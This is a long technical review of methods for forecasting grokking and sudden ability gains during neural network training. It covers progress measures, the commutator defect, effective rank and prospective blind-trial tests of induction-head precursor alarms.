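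Someone who knows the mechanism can distinguish an ability that is still forming from one that is masked by testing each checkpoint twice, once intact and once with only the key frequencies left in place. If both versions fail, the ability is still forming. If only the intact version fails, the ability is masked. Nanda and colleagues plotted the accuracy of both versions during training and found that the restricted one was ahead. They concluded that the network had learned to generalise before it removed the noise.

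I'd be wary of putting the boundary exactly at step 9,400, though the table invites it.

The restricted loss was still falling during cleanup, and its curve bent at about the point where the held-out loss began to drop, so the mechanism was still improving when its effect began to show in the held-out loss. The mechanism did improve for a time without lowering the held-out loss, but for less than the full 8,000 steps.

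While an ability is still forming, developers need a forecast of how many training steps remain, because they can still stop the run before the ability arrives. Stopping the run doesn't help with a masked ability, because the saved weights already contain the mechanism, so developers need to know that it is already there. Suppose a developer had tested the addition network at step 9,000, found that it failed on new sums, and released it. Within about 5,000 more steps, anyone who continued training it with weight decay would have had a network that could add. Recording the ability as "not yet present" at that checkpoint would have understated the problem, even with a warning.

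Deletion can also mislead in the other direction, by supplying an ability that the network never had. If every weight in the simplified parity network starts at 1, and someone deletes the weights at the irrelevant positions before any training, each block's sum becomes just its one relevant number. The product of those numbers is always the right answer, but only because the person deleting the weights knew which positions mattered.

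A fair test therefore applies the same deletion to an early checkpoint, where the remaining frequencies should give poor answers. The addition study passes this test, because the restricted loss stayed high during memorisation even though it used the same five frequencies that later gave near-perfect answers.

### The hindsight problem

Both measures need the key frequencies, which the team read off the finished weights, and the frequencies differ from run to run. These are the ones that five networks with identical designs ended up using:

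| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The five runs used 17 different frequencies, and no frequency appeared in more than two runs. A restricted loss built from the main run would keep none of the frequencies that the seed 2 network relied on, so it would probably have stayed high while that network learned to add.

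In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues get around this by computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which gives broadly similar curves. A forecaster could do the same during a live run without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. But this is only a partial solution, because it still assumes that the network will add by rotating around circles, which Nanda and colleagues discovered by taking apart a network that had already learned to do it.

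It may be possible in principle to predict which frequency each neuron will adopt by examining its initial weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler network with two layers and no attention. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a faint mixture of all the frequencies, and these compete during training. The winner is the one that starts out strongest and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights are closest to lining up. It grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one left.

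That would predict the frequency but not the timing. The proof also relies on a simplified kind of neuron and very small starting weights. In the main experiments, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies available for addition modulo 23, so there was no smaller set of network-wide winners to predict. Those experiments also trained on the whole addition table, which left no held-out sums on which grokking could occur. When He and colleagues held some sums back, they found a perturbed version of the same competition during memorisation, followed by two stages of generalisation in which weight decay removed the residue.

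The addition study found no way to predict when a network would grok. All five of its runs finished memorising by about step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. Changing weight decay tenfold moved the average time to grok between roughly 3,000 and 20,000 steps. A forecaster watching the excluded loss climb would know that the network was heading towards the general method, but not whether it would arrive in 1,000 steps or 10,000.

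The measure seems to avoid false alarms. The excluded loss did not rise in a network that was trained without weight decay and never grokked, though the published example is a single seed.

Researchers disagree about what a progress measure is for. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that earlier work offers no theory of why its measures track grokking, and they call the Fourier-based ones overly complex and impractical. They instead propose the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, which takes one line to compute. It changes almost identically to the held-out loss, which they present as a strength.

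A measure that moves with the held-out loss gives no lead time, which is close to a fatal flaw for someone who wants a warning. Their formal definition requires only that the measure reveal whether the phenomenon has occurred, so the held-out loss itself would qualify. They also say that evenly spaced embeddings are not enough for grokking, because the choice of training examples limits how well the network can do. A forecaster who treated even spacing as a sign of coming success could therefore raise false alarms.

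### When the next network learns a different algorithm

The obvious answer to the hindsight problem is to reverse engineer one trained network and use the findings to monitor the next. Nanda and colleagues suggest something like this for large models, where researchers would use small models they fully understand to guide measurements on larger ones they understand only in part. This approach works only if the next network learns the same method as the first.

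Their own evidence on that point was encouraging. They varied the number of layers, the share of the table used for training and the modulus, and every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of rotation. The rotation formula accounted for only 71 to 74% of the variation in output scores in networks trained with light dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, compared with 95% in the main run.

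Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a modest change in a network's design was enough to produce a different algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention learned the rotation method, which they call the Clock. This method has to multiply quantities from one input by quantities from the other, which attention makes possible. Networks with constant attention, which always gives the two inputs the same weight, lacked this way of multiplying and learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

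The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre through 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on the same line through the centre, and each sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The algorithm is named after the slices that these lines cut the face into.

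The Pizza method breaks down when the inputs sit opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The Pizza's score for the right answer therefore depends on how far apart the inputs are, unlike the Clock's. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that inputs opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. A Pizza network with only one circle got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The Clock network with three circles got all of them right.

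Zhong and colleagues turned the dependence on distance into a measure that is near 0 when distance explains most of the variation in the right answer's score and near 1 when it explains little. The measure was 0.17 for their typical Pizza network and 0.85 for their typical Clock network. When they varied the width of the networks and the strength of attention, the learned algorithm switched sharply between the two. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others learned solutions in which the numbers did not form a circle.

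The restricted loss, a measure built for the Clock, would probably still be of some use on a Pizza network. Zhong and his co-authors fitted the Clock's formula to single circles from a Pizza network, and it explained about 75% of the variation in the output, compared with 99% for the Pizza's own formula. So the restricted loss should fall as a Pizza forms. But it keeps only the part of the output that depends on a + b. This removes the dependence on the distance between a and b that makes the Pizza fail on opposite pairs, so the measure would make the network look more capable than it is. On solutions without circles, it might show little or no progress, and a forecaster would take that as a sign that no sudden gain was coming.

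McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract procedure, which is related to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder alone allows several numbers, but only 10 fits both. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons responds to a set of answers that are near one another on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups have in common.

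They tested this on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, including both Clocks and Pizzas, and on both prime and non-prime moduli. Individual neurons were close to pure waves throughout, and the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. This suggests that forecasters could measure something both algorithms share, such as how much of each neuron's activity a single frequency explains. The result covers only modular addition, and the team leaves its extension to other kinds of arithmetic as a hypothesis for others to test.

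Research on that wider hypothesis shows that reverse engineering can produce conflicting accounts of how networks work. According to McCracken and colleagues, one group proposed that networks trained to compose permutations use a generalised version of the rotation method. Another group then reverse engineered networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that they use a different mechanism. If the second group is right, a progress measure based on the first account would have tracked an algorithm the networks never used.

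## Warning signals that do not require reverse engineering

A forecaster does not know which algorithm a new network will learn, so several researchers have looked for numbers that anyone can compute from any network. Such a number is more useful if it changes well before the network generalises, takes little compute, and gives no false alarms in negative runs, the training runs in which the network never generalises.

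### Oscillations in the training loss

The candidate that takes the least extra work uses the loss curve, which every developer already records. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noticed that the loss of networks that grok tends to swing up and down. Earlier work had linked grokking to the slingshot effect, a repeating cycle of stable and unstable training. Notsawo and colleagues asked whether the first few hundred training steps are enough to predict whether a network will grok.

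Researchers trained small transformers with many combinations of weight decay and learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. They took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its smooth trend, and measured how strongly the remainder oscillated. Across the combinations, the pattern of oscillation strength looked similar to the pattern of held-out accuracy after 10,000 steps.

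The forecast can be made after 4% of the run and takes almost no compute. In a blog post also titled *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo adds that measures of this kind generally need only the training data, so a developer would not have to hold back any examples.

However, the evidence is a resemblance between charts. Notsawo and colleagues set no threshold, so nobody can count how many runs the method would have predicted correctly. High learning rates made the loss oscillate more without producing grokking. They also accepted that either a positive or a negative correlation with generalisation might be informative, so it is unclear what reading a forecaster should treat as a warning. Howe used the oscillations as a baseline for his own forecasts and says they predict whether a network will grok, but not when.

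The study included many settings that failed to generalise, but it is hard to be sure that a run has failed. The team fitted a curve to the time that successful networks needed, and stopped other runs 1,000 steps after the time the curve predicted. For modular addition, the curve gives about 5,600 steps when the network sees 30% of the table and about 97,000 when it sees 20%. A setting that learns more slowly could therefore be recorded as a failure, and the team acknowledged that longer training might have changed some results.

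### Information that neurons carry jointly

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured how neurons share information. Suppose someone tosses two coins, then sets a third to heads if the first two differ and tails if they match. Any one coin reveals nothing about another, but any two reveal the third. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. If all three coins always match, each carries the same information, which is called redundancy.

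The team used a quantity called O-information to tell the two apart. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2)·H(all) + the sum over each variable j of [H(j) − H(all except j)]

where H is entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. The first set of coins has two bits of uncertainty in total, one per coin and two per pair, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. For the matching coins, Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. Negative values mean that synergy dominates, and positive values mean that redundancy does.

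Clauw and colleagues applied this to a simple network without attention that had one hidden layer of 250 neurons and learned addition modulo 97. Checking every combination of neurons is impossible because each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. They therefore sorted the neurons into ten clusters and searched all 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters for the strongest synergy. They warn that the clusters may not capture how the neurons are really organised, and list scaling to larger networks as a limitation.

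With light weight decay, synergy peaked early, fell, then rose again before the network generalised. With heavier weight decay, there was one larger peak, and generalisation followed directly. The team proposed the early peak as a predictor of grokking, but did not report how many steps before grokking it occurs or how high it must be to count. The published curves are also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which a forecaster can't do during a live run because the maximum synergy isn't yet known.

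Clauw and colleagues also checked settings that never grokked. With weight decay of 10 or 50, synergy stayed lower, and when the initial weights were too small or too large, it dropped and never recovered. These cases are easy to tell from grokking, since even the lower of the two failing weight decays was five times the highest successful one. A forecaster needs to distinguish a run that will grok from one that nearly does. The team called for more models and statistical tests before anyone relies on the synergy peak.

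### The commutator defect

The most developed warning signal that does not require reverse engineering comes from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) and measures whether the order of two training steps matters.

Suppose a network has a single weight, currently 0.5. One batch of examples pulls the weight towards 0 and another pulls it towards 1, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. If the first batch goes first, the weight moves to 0.45 and then to 0.505. If the second goes first, it moves to 0.55 and then to 0.495. The final weights differ by 0.01 because the loss is curved, meaning that the strength of each pull depends on where the weight is. If each pull were constant, both orders would give the same final weight.

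The commutator defect is this mismatch divided by the sizes of the two steps:

D = ‖θ(A then B) − θ(B then A)‖ / (‖η·g(A)‖ × ‖η·g(B)‖)

θ stands for the weights after both steps, g(A) and g(B) are the gradients (the directions and strengths of the two pulls at the starting point), η is the step size, and the double bars mean length. In the example, both steps have length 0.05, so D = 0.01 / 0.0025 = 4.

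Every 100 to 500 training steps, Xu calculated D for five random pairs of batches and took the median. The alarm goes off when the median exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level, which is the median of the first three measurements. Each pair requires four forward and backward passes. If the batches are the same size as the training batches, this adds about 20% to the training compute when done every 100 steps and about 4% when done every 500.

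Xu had previously studied the signal on modular arithmetic and now tried two other tasks. In SCAN, a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, training on 2,048 of about 14,000 examples. In the Dyck task, a network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and reports at each position how many are still open. It trained on only 50 strings. Xu counted the event as having occurred when held-out accuracy was at least 98% on three tests in a row.

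Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked, and 11 of those gave a usable warning. The twelfth grokked without setting off the alarm. These seven runs show the range:

| Learning rate | Alarm (step) | Event (step) | Lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 | 112,000 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 | 27,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.0001 | 700 | 6,500 | 5,800 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
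| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 |
| 0.001 | none | 2,500 | none |

On the Dyck task, 15 of 16 runs grokked. Xu's run-by-run list shows an alarm before grokking in all 15, with lead times from 200 to 65,000 steps, although the summary gives the number as 14.

#### Why the alarm gives no date

Xu fitted a formula to the 11 SCAN runs, in which t is the step at which the network groks:

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

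For a network that groks at step 10,000, the formula gives a lead of about 7,800 steps. Because the exponent is above 1, the lead grows proportionally faster than the length of the run. Xu sees this as a strength, since the warning would be longest in the slowest and most expensive runs.

For runs that grok after about step 39,000, the SCAN formula puts the warning before the start of training. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000, and the formula gives it a lead of about 140,000 steps, which is 25,000 more than the run had. The formula therefore fails within the range of its own data and shouldn't be extrapolated to longer runs. The Dyck formula, 0.239 × t^1.13, has the same problem for runs that grok after about step 51,000, and the slowest Dyck run grokked at step 68,000.

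The formula has this shape mostly because the SCAN alarms all came at about the same time, between steps 700 and 3,000, while the events ranged from step 1,700 to step 115,000. If the alarm always went off at step 1,500, a network that grokked at step 2,000 would have a lead of 25% of its run, and one that grokked at step 100,000 would have a lead of 98.5%. The share would grow with the length of the run even if the alarm carried no information about timing. The close fit (R² = 0.99) is also unsurprising, because the lead is t minus the alarm step, which varied much less than t.

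A forecaster in the middle of a training run knows when the alarm went off but not when the model will grok. Solving the SCAN formula for the grokking step, given an alarm at step 1,500, gives two answers, about 4,700 and about 29,000. The two SCAN runs that had an alarm at step 1,500 grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000, even though they differed only in their random seed. Of the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, the one with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) grokked last, and the one with the latest alarm (step 13,500) grokked first.

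The lead times also depend on how Xu defined the event. In a separate analysis of six of the runs, Xu used the first time that accuracy reached 95%:

| Task | Mean lead, 95% reached once | Mean lead, 98% on three tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, learning rate 0.0001 | 2,033 steps | 5,767 steps |
| Dyck, learning rate 0.001 | 800 steps | 4,733 steps |

The alarms are the same in both columns. One Dyck run at the highest learning rate is more extreme, because its accuracy kept rising above 98% and falling back. It first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but did not stay above it for three consecutive tests until step 11,900. Xu counts this as a lead of 11,000 steps, but the alarm gave no advance warning of the ability's first appearance.

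#### Did the alarm stay quiet when nothing happened?

Xu reports no false positives among six control runs trained without weight decay, three for each task, on the grounds that none of them grokked. A false positive would usually mean that the alarm went off in one of those runs, and Xu doesn't report whether it did. In the earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature in networks that never grokked still grew by a factor of 30 to 50, well above the tenfold threshold, so the alarm would probably have gone off in those runs too, unless the absolute floor prevented it.

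The formula suggests one reason to expect this. If the two batches in the one-weight example pull towards 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0 and 1, and each step still covers a tenth of the distance, the curvature is the same but the steps are ten times smaller, and the defect rises from 4 to 40. A network that has memorised its training examples also has small gradients, because there is little left to correct. Part of the rise in the defect could therefore come from memorisation, which happens whether or not the network goes on to generalise.

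Xu did find a related measure that separated grokking runs from controls without weight decay. In grokking runs on the Dyck task, the mismatch aligned two to three times as strongly with the directions in which the network was learning as with random directions. In the controls, the ratio stayed near 1. This is more promising than the raw alarm, but Xu reports it for only one task and one learning rate and doesn't turn it into an alarm rule.

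#### What happens when researchers change the defect

To test whether the defect contributes to grokking, Xu retrained networks while either amplifying the mismatch or suppressing the part of each update that lay outside the main directions of learning:

| Change to training | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large push along the mismatch | no effect | did not grok | about 50% faster |
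| Repeated small noise | no effect | faster | about 40% faster |
| Removing updates outside the main directions | did not grok | much slower | about 50% slower |
| Penalising those updates | did not grok | did not grok | slower |

Xu reports that noise gives a speed-up of about 32% on SCAN relative to the fastest unmodified run. But the step counts, 8,500 with noise and 9,500 without, imply a speed-up closer to 11%.

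Suppression slowed or stopped grokking on all three tasks, so the updates it removed do matter. But this is limited evidence for the warning signal, because blocking a large part of a network's updates would slow most kinds of learning. Amplification is a more specific test, and its results differ by task. On modular arithmetic it had no effect, even though the defect still rose before grokking. A signal can give good warning without being a cause, as a barometer does. But if the link is only a correlation, there is less reason to expect it to hold in a different kind of network, and the largest network Xu tested had about 1.5 million weights.

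### Internal changes that come too late

Some internal changes reliably accompany grokking but arrive after it, too late to serve as a warning. The best-studied is the fall in effective rank. A weight matrix acts on its input along separate directions, some stronger than others, and effective rank is roughly the number of directions that matter. A matrix with two equally strong directions has an effective rank of 2, while one with 90% of its strength in one direction and 10% in the other has an effective rank of about 1.4. A falling effective rank seems like a natural warning sign because a general rule needs fewer directions than a memorised list.

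Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested this on 30 one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97, 29 of which grokked. All 29 memorised their training examples within 250 steps, but they reached 95% held-out accuracy at very different times, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The timing of the fall in rank tracked generalisation almost exactly, rather than memorisation. The steepest fall in the rank of one of the network's main weight matrices came about 900 steps after the network reached 95% held-out accuracy, whether that happened early or late.

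The fall in effective rank does begin earlier, on average about 1,900 steps before held-out accuracy reaches 95%. That still gives little warning, because in 28 of the 29 networks held-out accuracy had already passed 10% by then, so an ordinary test would have shown the change first. Mehendale and Chopra also defined the start of the fall relative to its steepest point, which nobody can identify until it has passed. They had to ignore the first 4,000 steps because weight decay shrinks the random initial weights and lowers the effective rank in every network, including those that never grok.

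In seven transformers that memorised without generalising, the effective rank fell by 15 to 23% after step 4,000, compared with about 60% in those that grokked. The measure therefore distinguishes the two groups well, but only once the outcome is visible. The team also tested whether forcing some matrices to have low rank from the start would bring grokking forward, and found that it did not. Limiting the rank of the matrix that represents the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking in the time allowed. The team concluded that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause.

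The delay can be much longer in other designs. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the effective rank of the embedding kept falling for 10,000 steps or more after networks generalised. In a transformer without layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals between layers, 87% of this compression was complete when the network grokked. Adding layer normalisation alone cut that to 25%. A forecaster who measured the delay in one design could not assume the same delay in another.

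Whether a signal comes before or after grokking can also depend on the task or on where it is measured. Xu tracked how much of the weights' movement lay along a single direction. That share began to fall before grokking on the Dyck task and modular arithmetic, but was still rising after grokking on SCAN. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) examined the network's activations, the values it computes while processing an input, instead of its weights. It reports that the effective dimension of the last hidden layer fell below half its initial value well before the network generalised. That would make it a leading signal, but the timing comes from the four runs out of five that grokked. The analysis left out the fifth run, the only one that could have shown whether the same collapse happens without generalisation.

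### Early signals that appear in every run

A signal can also fail by moving early in every run. One example is how close the neurons in an addition network are to pure waves, which Mehendale and Chopra measured with a score of about 0.02 to 0.03 for random weights and 0.5 for a neuron tuned to one frequency.

The score rose before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked. But it also set off the alarm in all seven transformers that never grokked, and in all five simpler networks trained on randomly shuffled answers, which had no rule to learn. A study of successful runs alone would have missed these false alarms. In the simpler networks, the alarm went off at the end of whatever starting period was chosen as the baseline. The paper concludes that the score tracks training progress and does not show that generalisation is approaching.

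Howe tested an indicator that needs no knowledge of the ability being forecast. It was based on the spectrum of the network's internal values, and it also failed when he tried to confirm it. He notes that another group had proposed related indicators for four kinds of transition but did not report lead times, false-alarm rates or a comparison with simpler signals.

### The local learning coefficient

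The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. It measures how quickly the region of nearby weight settings with almost equally low loss shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. For a single weight w with loss w², making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the region 100-fold, and the coefficient is 1/2. With loss w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, the region shrinks only 10-fold, and the coefficient is 1/4. A lower value means that more of the nearby settings work about equally well, so the solution is in effect simpler. Researchers can't measure the region directly in a large network, so they estimate the coefficient by letting the weights wander randomly around a checkpoint and recording how the loss changes. This needs no knowledge of the algorithm,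 but it adds a sampling run at every checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the estimates change in transformers at the same points in training as known developments such as the formation of particular attention heads. But researchers have mostly made that match after training, when they could see the full curve and already knew the developments. A bend in the curve is much harder to recognise while it is happening, and because the coefficient describes the whole network, it does not identify the ability that is forming. Barez and colleagues found no demonstration that anyone had used it to predict a transition.

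## Testing a warning signal as a forecast

Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for early-warning signals inside a network is retrospective. Most researchers, like Nanda and colleagues, derive a measure from a fully trained network and then compute it on earlier checkpoints. A prospective test is harder because researchers must commit to a prediction before they know the outcome. Barez and colleagues consider prospective forecasting of safety-relevant abilities underdeveloped, and they would not call an early-warning signal reliable until it has passed a prospective test.

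A warning signal chosen in hindsight looks more reliable than it is. A researcher who knows when the jump came can try many metrics and thresholds and keep whichever happened to change beforehand. Most researchers also start from runs that had a jump, so they never see how often the same metric changes when no jump follows. Other sciences have the same problem. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) examined the standard warning signs for abrupt changes in ecosystems, climate and medicine, and identified classes of systems that always show these signs but never change abruptly.

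### What a forecast has to get right

Howe designed his study to supply the missing tests, and he compares indicators that nobody has scored to weather lore.

The event needs a definition that nothing later in the run can change. Howe first defined it as the point where a run reached half of its own highest score. In one public model, a single odd reading late in training raised the highest score and so moved the date of the event. A forecaster also could not use that definition during a run, because nobody knows the highest score until training ends. Howe then switched to absolute criteria that a network has to meet on consecutive tests.

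Lead time also needs rules. Howe allows one alarm per run. An alarm after the event counts as zero lead time, and a run where the ability arrives without any alarm counts as a miss. He reports lead time together with rank correlation, which compares the order in which the runs set off the alarm with the order in which they reached the event. A value of 1 means the orders match exactly. Correlation alone isn't enough, because an alarm that went off one step before every event would score 1 but give no useful notice.

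An alarm that goes off early in every run is useless despite its long lead time, so the forecaster has to limit false alarms. Howe set his thresholds on one group of runs, allowing at most 5% of the negative runs to trigger the alarm, and then tested them on held-out runs. He required at least five negative runs in each group after a fit with only one went wrong. With five negative runs, a single false alarm is a 20% rate, so the 5% cap allows none, and seeing none in five runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

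Some negative runs fail to develop an ability only because training stopped too soon, so an alarm in one of them may well be right. Howe therefore also created negative runs by withholding the data that an ability depends on or by building a network that could not support it.

A forecast of "soon" is hard to prove wrong, so each warning should come with a range of training steps and a stated chance that the event will fall inside it. Howe set his ranges by split-conformal calibration. He applied his rule to runs whose outcomes he knew, measured how far off its predictions were, and made the range wide enough that it should contain 90% of events. He then counted how many events in other runs fell inside their ranges.

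The hardest test is a blind trial. The forecaster fixes every number in the rule, publishes it, trains new networks, and scores them once.

### Forecasts of grokking

Howe started with 466 grokking runs he had already trained for other purposes. Some were transformers learning modular arithmetic, and others were simpler networks learning to recognize handwritten digits. In many runs he had altered the training, which shifted the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

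One alteration, which Howe (2026) describes in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, shows how such runs can supply negatives. He trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 97 and added a second training goal, which pulled together the network's internal representations of sums in the same group. He then varied only the grouping:

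| Grouping of the sums | Runs that generalised within 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
| No second goal | 10 of 10 |
| Same value of a + b (the right answer) | 22 of 30 |
| Same value of a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups of matching sizes | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but it needs the same rotation-like features, which is probably why it did little harm. The random groups can only be memorised, and they blocked generalisation completely. The twenty blocked runs had the same design, task and length as the successful ones, so a forecaster can't use those trivial features to tell them apart.

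Howe's best forecaster for the handwritten digits combined several internal readings. On held-out runs, it gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising, with no false alarms in the blocked networks. He then tested it prospectively on new runs, some of which used a setting that was new to the forecaster. He had declared in advance that a median lead of 5,200 steps would count as a success, and the median lead was 18,000 steps.

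The forecaster failed when the training recipe changed. It relied partly on the weight norm, the overall size of the network's weights. In ordinary grokking runs, weight decay shrinks the norm at a fairly regular pace, so the norm shows roughly how far a run has progressed. Howe's alterations broke that link by holding the norm at levels where unaltered networks never generalise. When he tuned forecasters on unaltered runs and tested them on altered ones, the median lead of the norm alone fell to zero, and the combined forecaster failed too. The new recipe had disrupted the readings that helped it avoid false alarms.

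A simpler measure, of how much of the task's structure the network's representations already held, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning. But it tended to raise false alarms on blocked networks that looked like successful ones. A developer who tunes a warning signal to avoid false alarms on last year's training recipe may therefore end up with one that never goes off on this year's.

Howe had some success with a compromise that combined the structure reading with a range of norms within which generalisation was possible. He took that range from his earlier experiments on the mechanism instead of fitting it to the data. The combined method gave a lead of 12,400 steps on the altered runs and missed none of the events. It depended on knowing why the norm mattered, since fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and handwritten digits in either direction.

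A forecasting test can give a different result when it includes networks that never generalise. In his earlier paper, Howe reported that internal structure formed before generalisation in all 95 runs and predicted it. When he later scored forecasters on arithmetic runs under the 5% cap, none passed. Some of the blocked networks had completed the internal structure without ever generalising, and their progress readings were higher than those of successful networks that had not yet generalised.

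The other failure was the spectral probe that needed no knowledge of the task. On validation runs it appeared to give the longest warning in the study, with a lead of 34,200 steps. On fresh runs it gave false alarms in blocked networks, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting which runs he had altered.

### The head that forms first

Howe then turned to language models' ability to continue a repeated sequence. This ability depends on the two attention heads in the "Marta Kowalczyk" example. The previous-token head labels each position with the word before it, and the induction head uses those labels to find what followed the current word last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had traced the sudden appearance of this circuit in language models. The previous-token head is a natural precursor because the induction head needs its labels.

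Howe measured how much of its attention a first-layer head gave to the preceding word, and the alarm went off when this score reached 0.10. The event the alarm was meant to predict occurred when the network's gain from having seen a random sequence before reached 2 nats on two tests in a row. A gain of 2 nats means that the network gives the right word roughly seven times as much probability as it otherwise would.

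He trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for the random seed, on an invented language. In this language, the likely next word depends only on the current one, and passages recur at varying distances, so a network can't succeed by always looking back the same number of words. He also trained 15 networks that could not acquire the ability. He trained ten of them on a version of the language without repeated passages and gave the other five only one layer, which is too few for this circuit.

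The strongest existing method needs no measurements during training at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (the number of passages per training step) and context sizes (the length of each passage). They fitted a formula to 35 models:

steps until induction heads form = constant / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)

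Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by about 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35%. The number of weights made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.98 for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. A developer can use this formula before training starts, which gives earlier notice than any alarm can. But it predicts the same time for every run with the same settings, so it can't distinguish between Howe's 30 runs, which differed only in their seeds.

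The precursor score predicted those differences well. The order in which the runs set off its alarm had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the order in which they acquired the ability, and the median lead was 975 steps. The training-loss alarm had the same correlation but a lead of only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. Howe had registered rank correlation as his only measure for this comparison. The two methods tied on it, so he reported the prediction as failed and added lead time as a measure.

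The precursor improves on the formula, but by less than the correlation suggests. All 30 events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A forecaster who had seen the earlier runs but measured nothing inside the new one could have picked a step in the middle and been wrong by no more than 900 steps. With the precursor, Howe could narrow the range from 1,750 steps to 300. He had required the latest event to come at least 1.3 times as late as the earliest, and the actual ratio was 1.31.

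### Blind trials and the ratio rule

Howe calibrated the range on 15 of the 30 runs and checked it on the other 15. The resulting rule was to raise the alarm at 0.10 and expect the event 825 to 1,125 steps later. He then froze the rule and tested it blind on new settings. The last trial used a different rule, as explained below.

| Runs | What was new | Forecast range after the alarm | Events inside the range |
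|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of the original 30 | nothing | about 300 steps wide | 15 of 15 |
| First blind trial | wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps later | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind trial | a different invented language | 825 to 1,125 steps later | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind trial | a new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

In the first two blind trials, the alarm came before the event in all 20 runs, and it did not go off in any of the six negative runs. Howe had required only seven successes out of ten in the first trial, and he had identified the fixed delay as the part of the rule most likely to fail.

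Forecasts that assumed a fixed delay between the warning and the event failed in tests designed to break them. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The forecasts had succeeded in the first two blind trials because the changes in those trials happened to leave the pace of learning about the same.

Howe then looked at all 80 usable runs in the project. Their event times covered a threefold range, but the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the event, with a median of 84.3% and a range of 73.9% to 89.8%. The event therefore comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step. This is more useful than the relation Xu found for the commutator defect, which gave no date, because a forecaster can apply it as soon as the alarm goes off.

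He found the ratio by looking back at earlier runs, so he fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 before running the third blind trial. All five ratios in the trial fell within that range, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a range that catches only 55% of events would catch five out of five about one time in twenty. The range was also wide enough to include all 80 earlier runs. The stronger evidence is that the five ratios all fell between 1.160 and 1.226, close to the median he had predicted.

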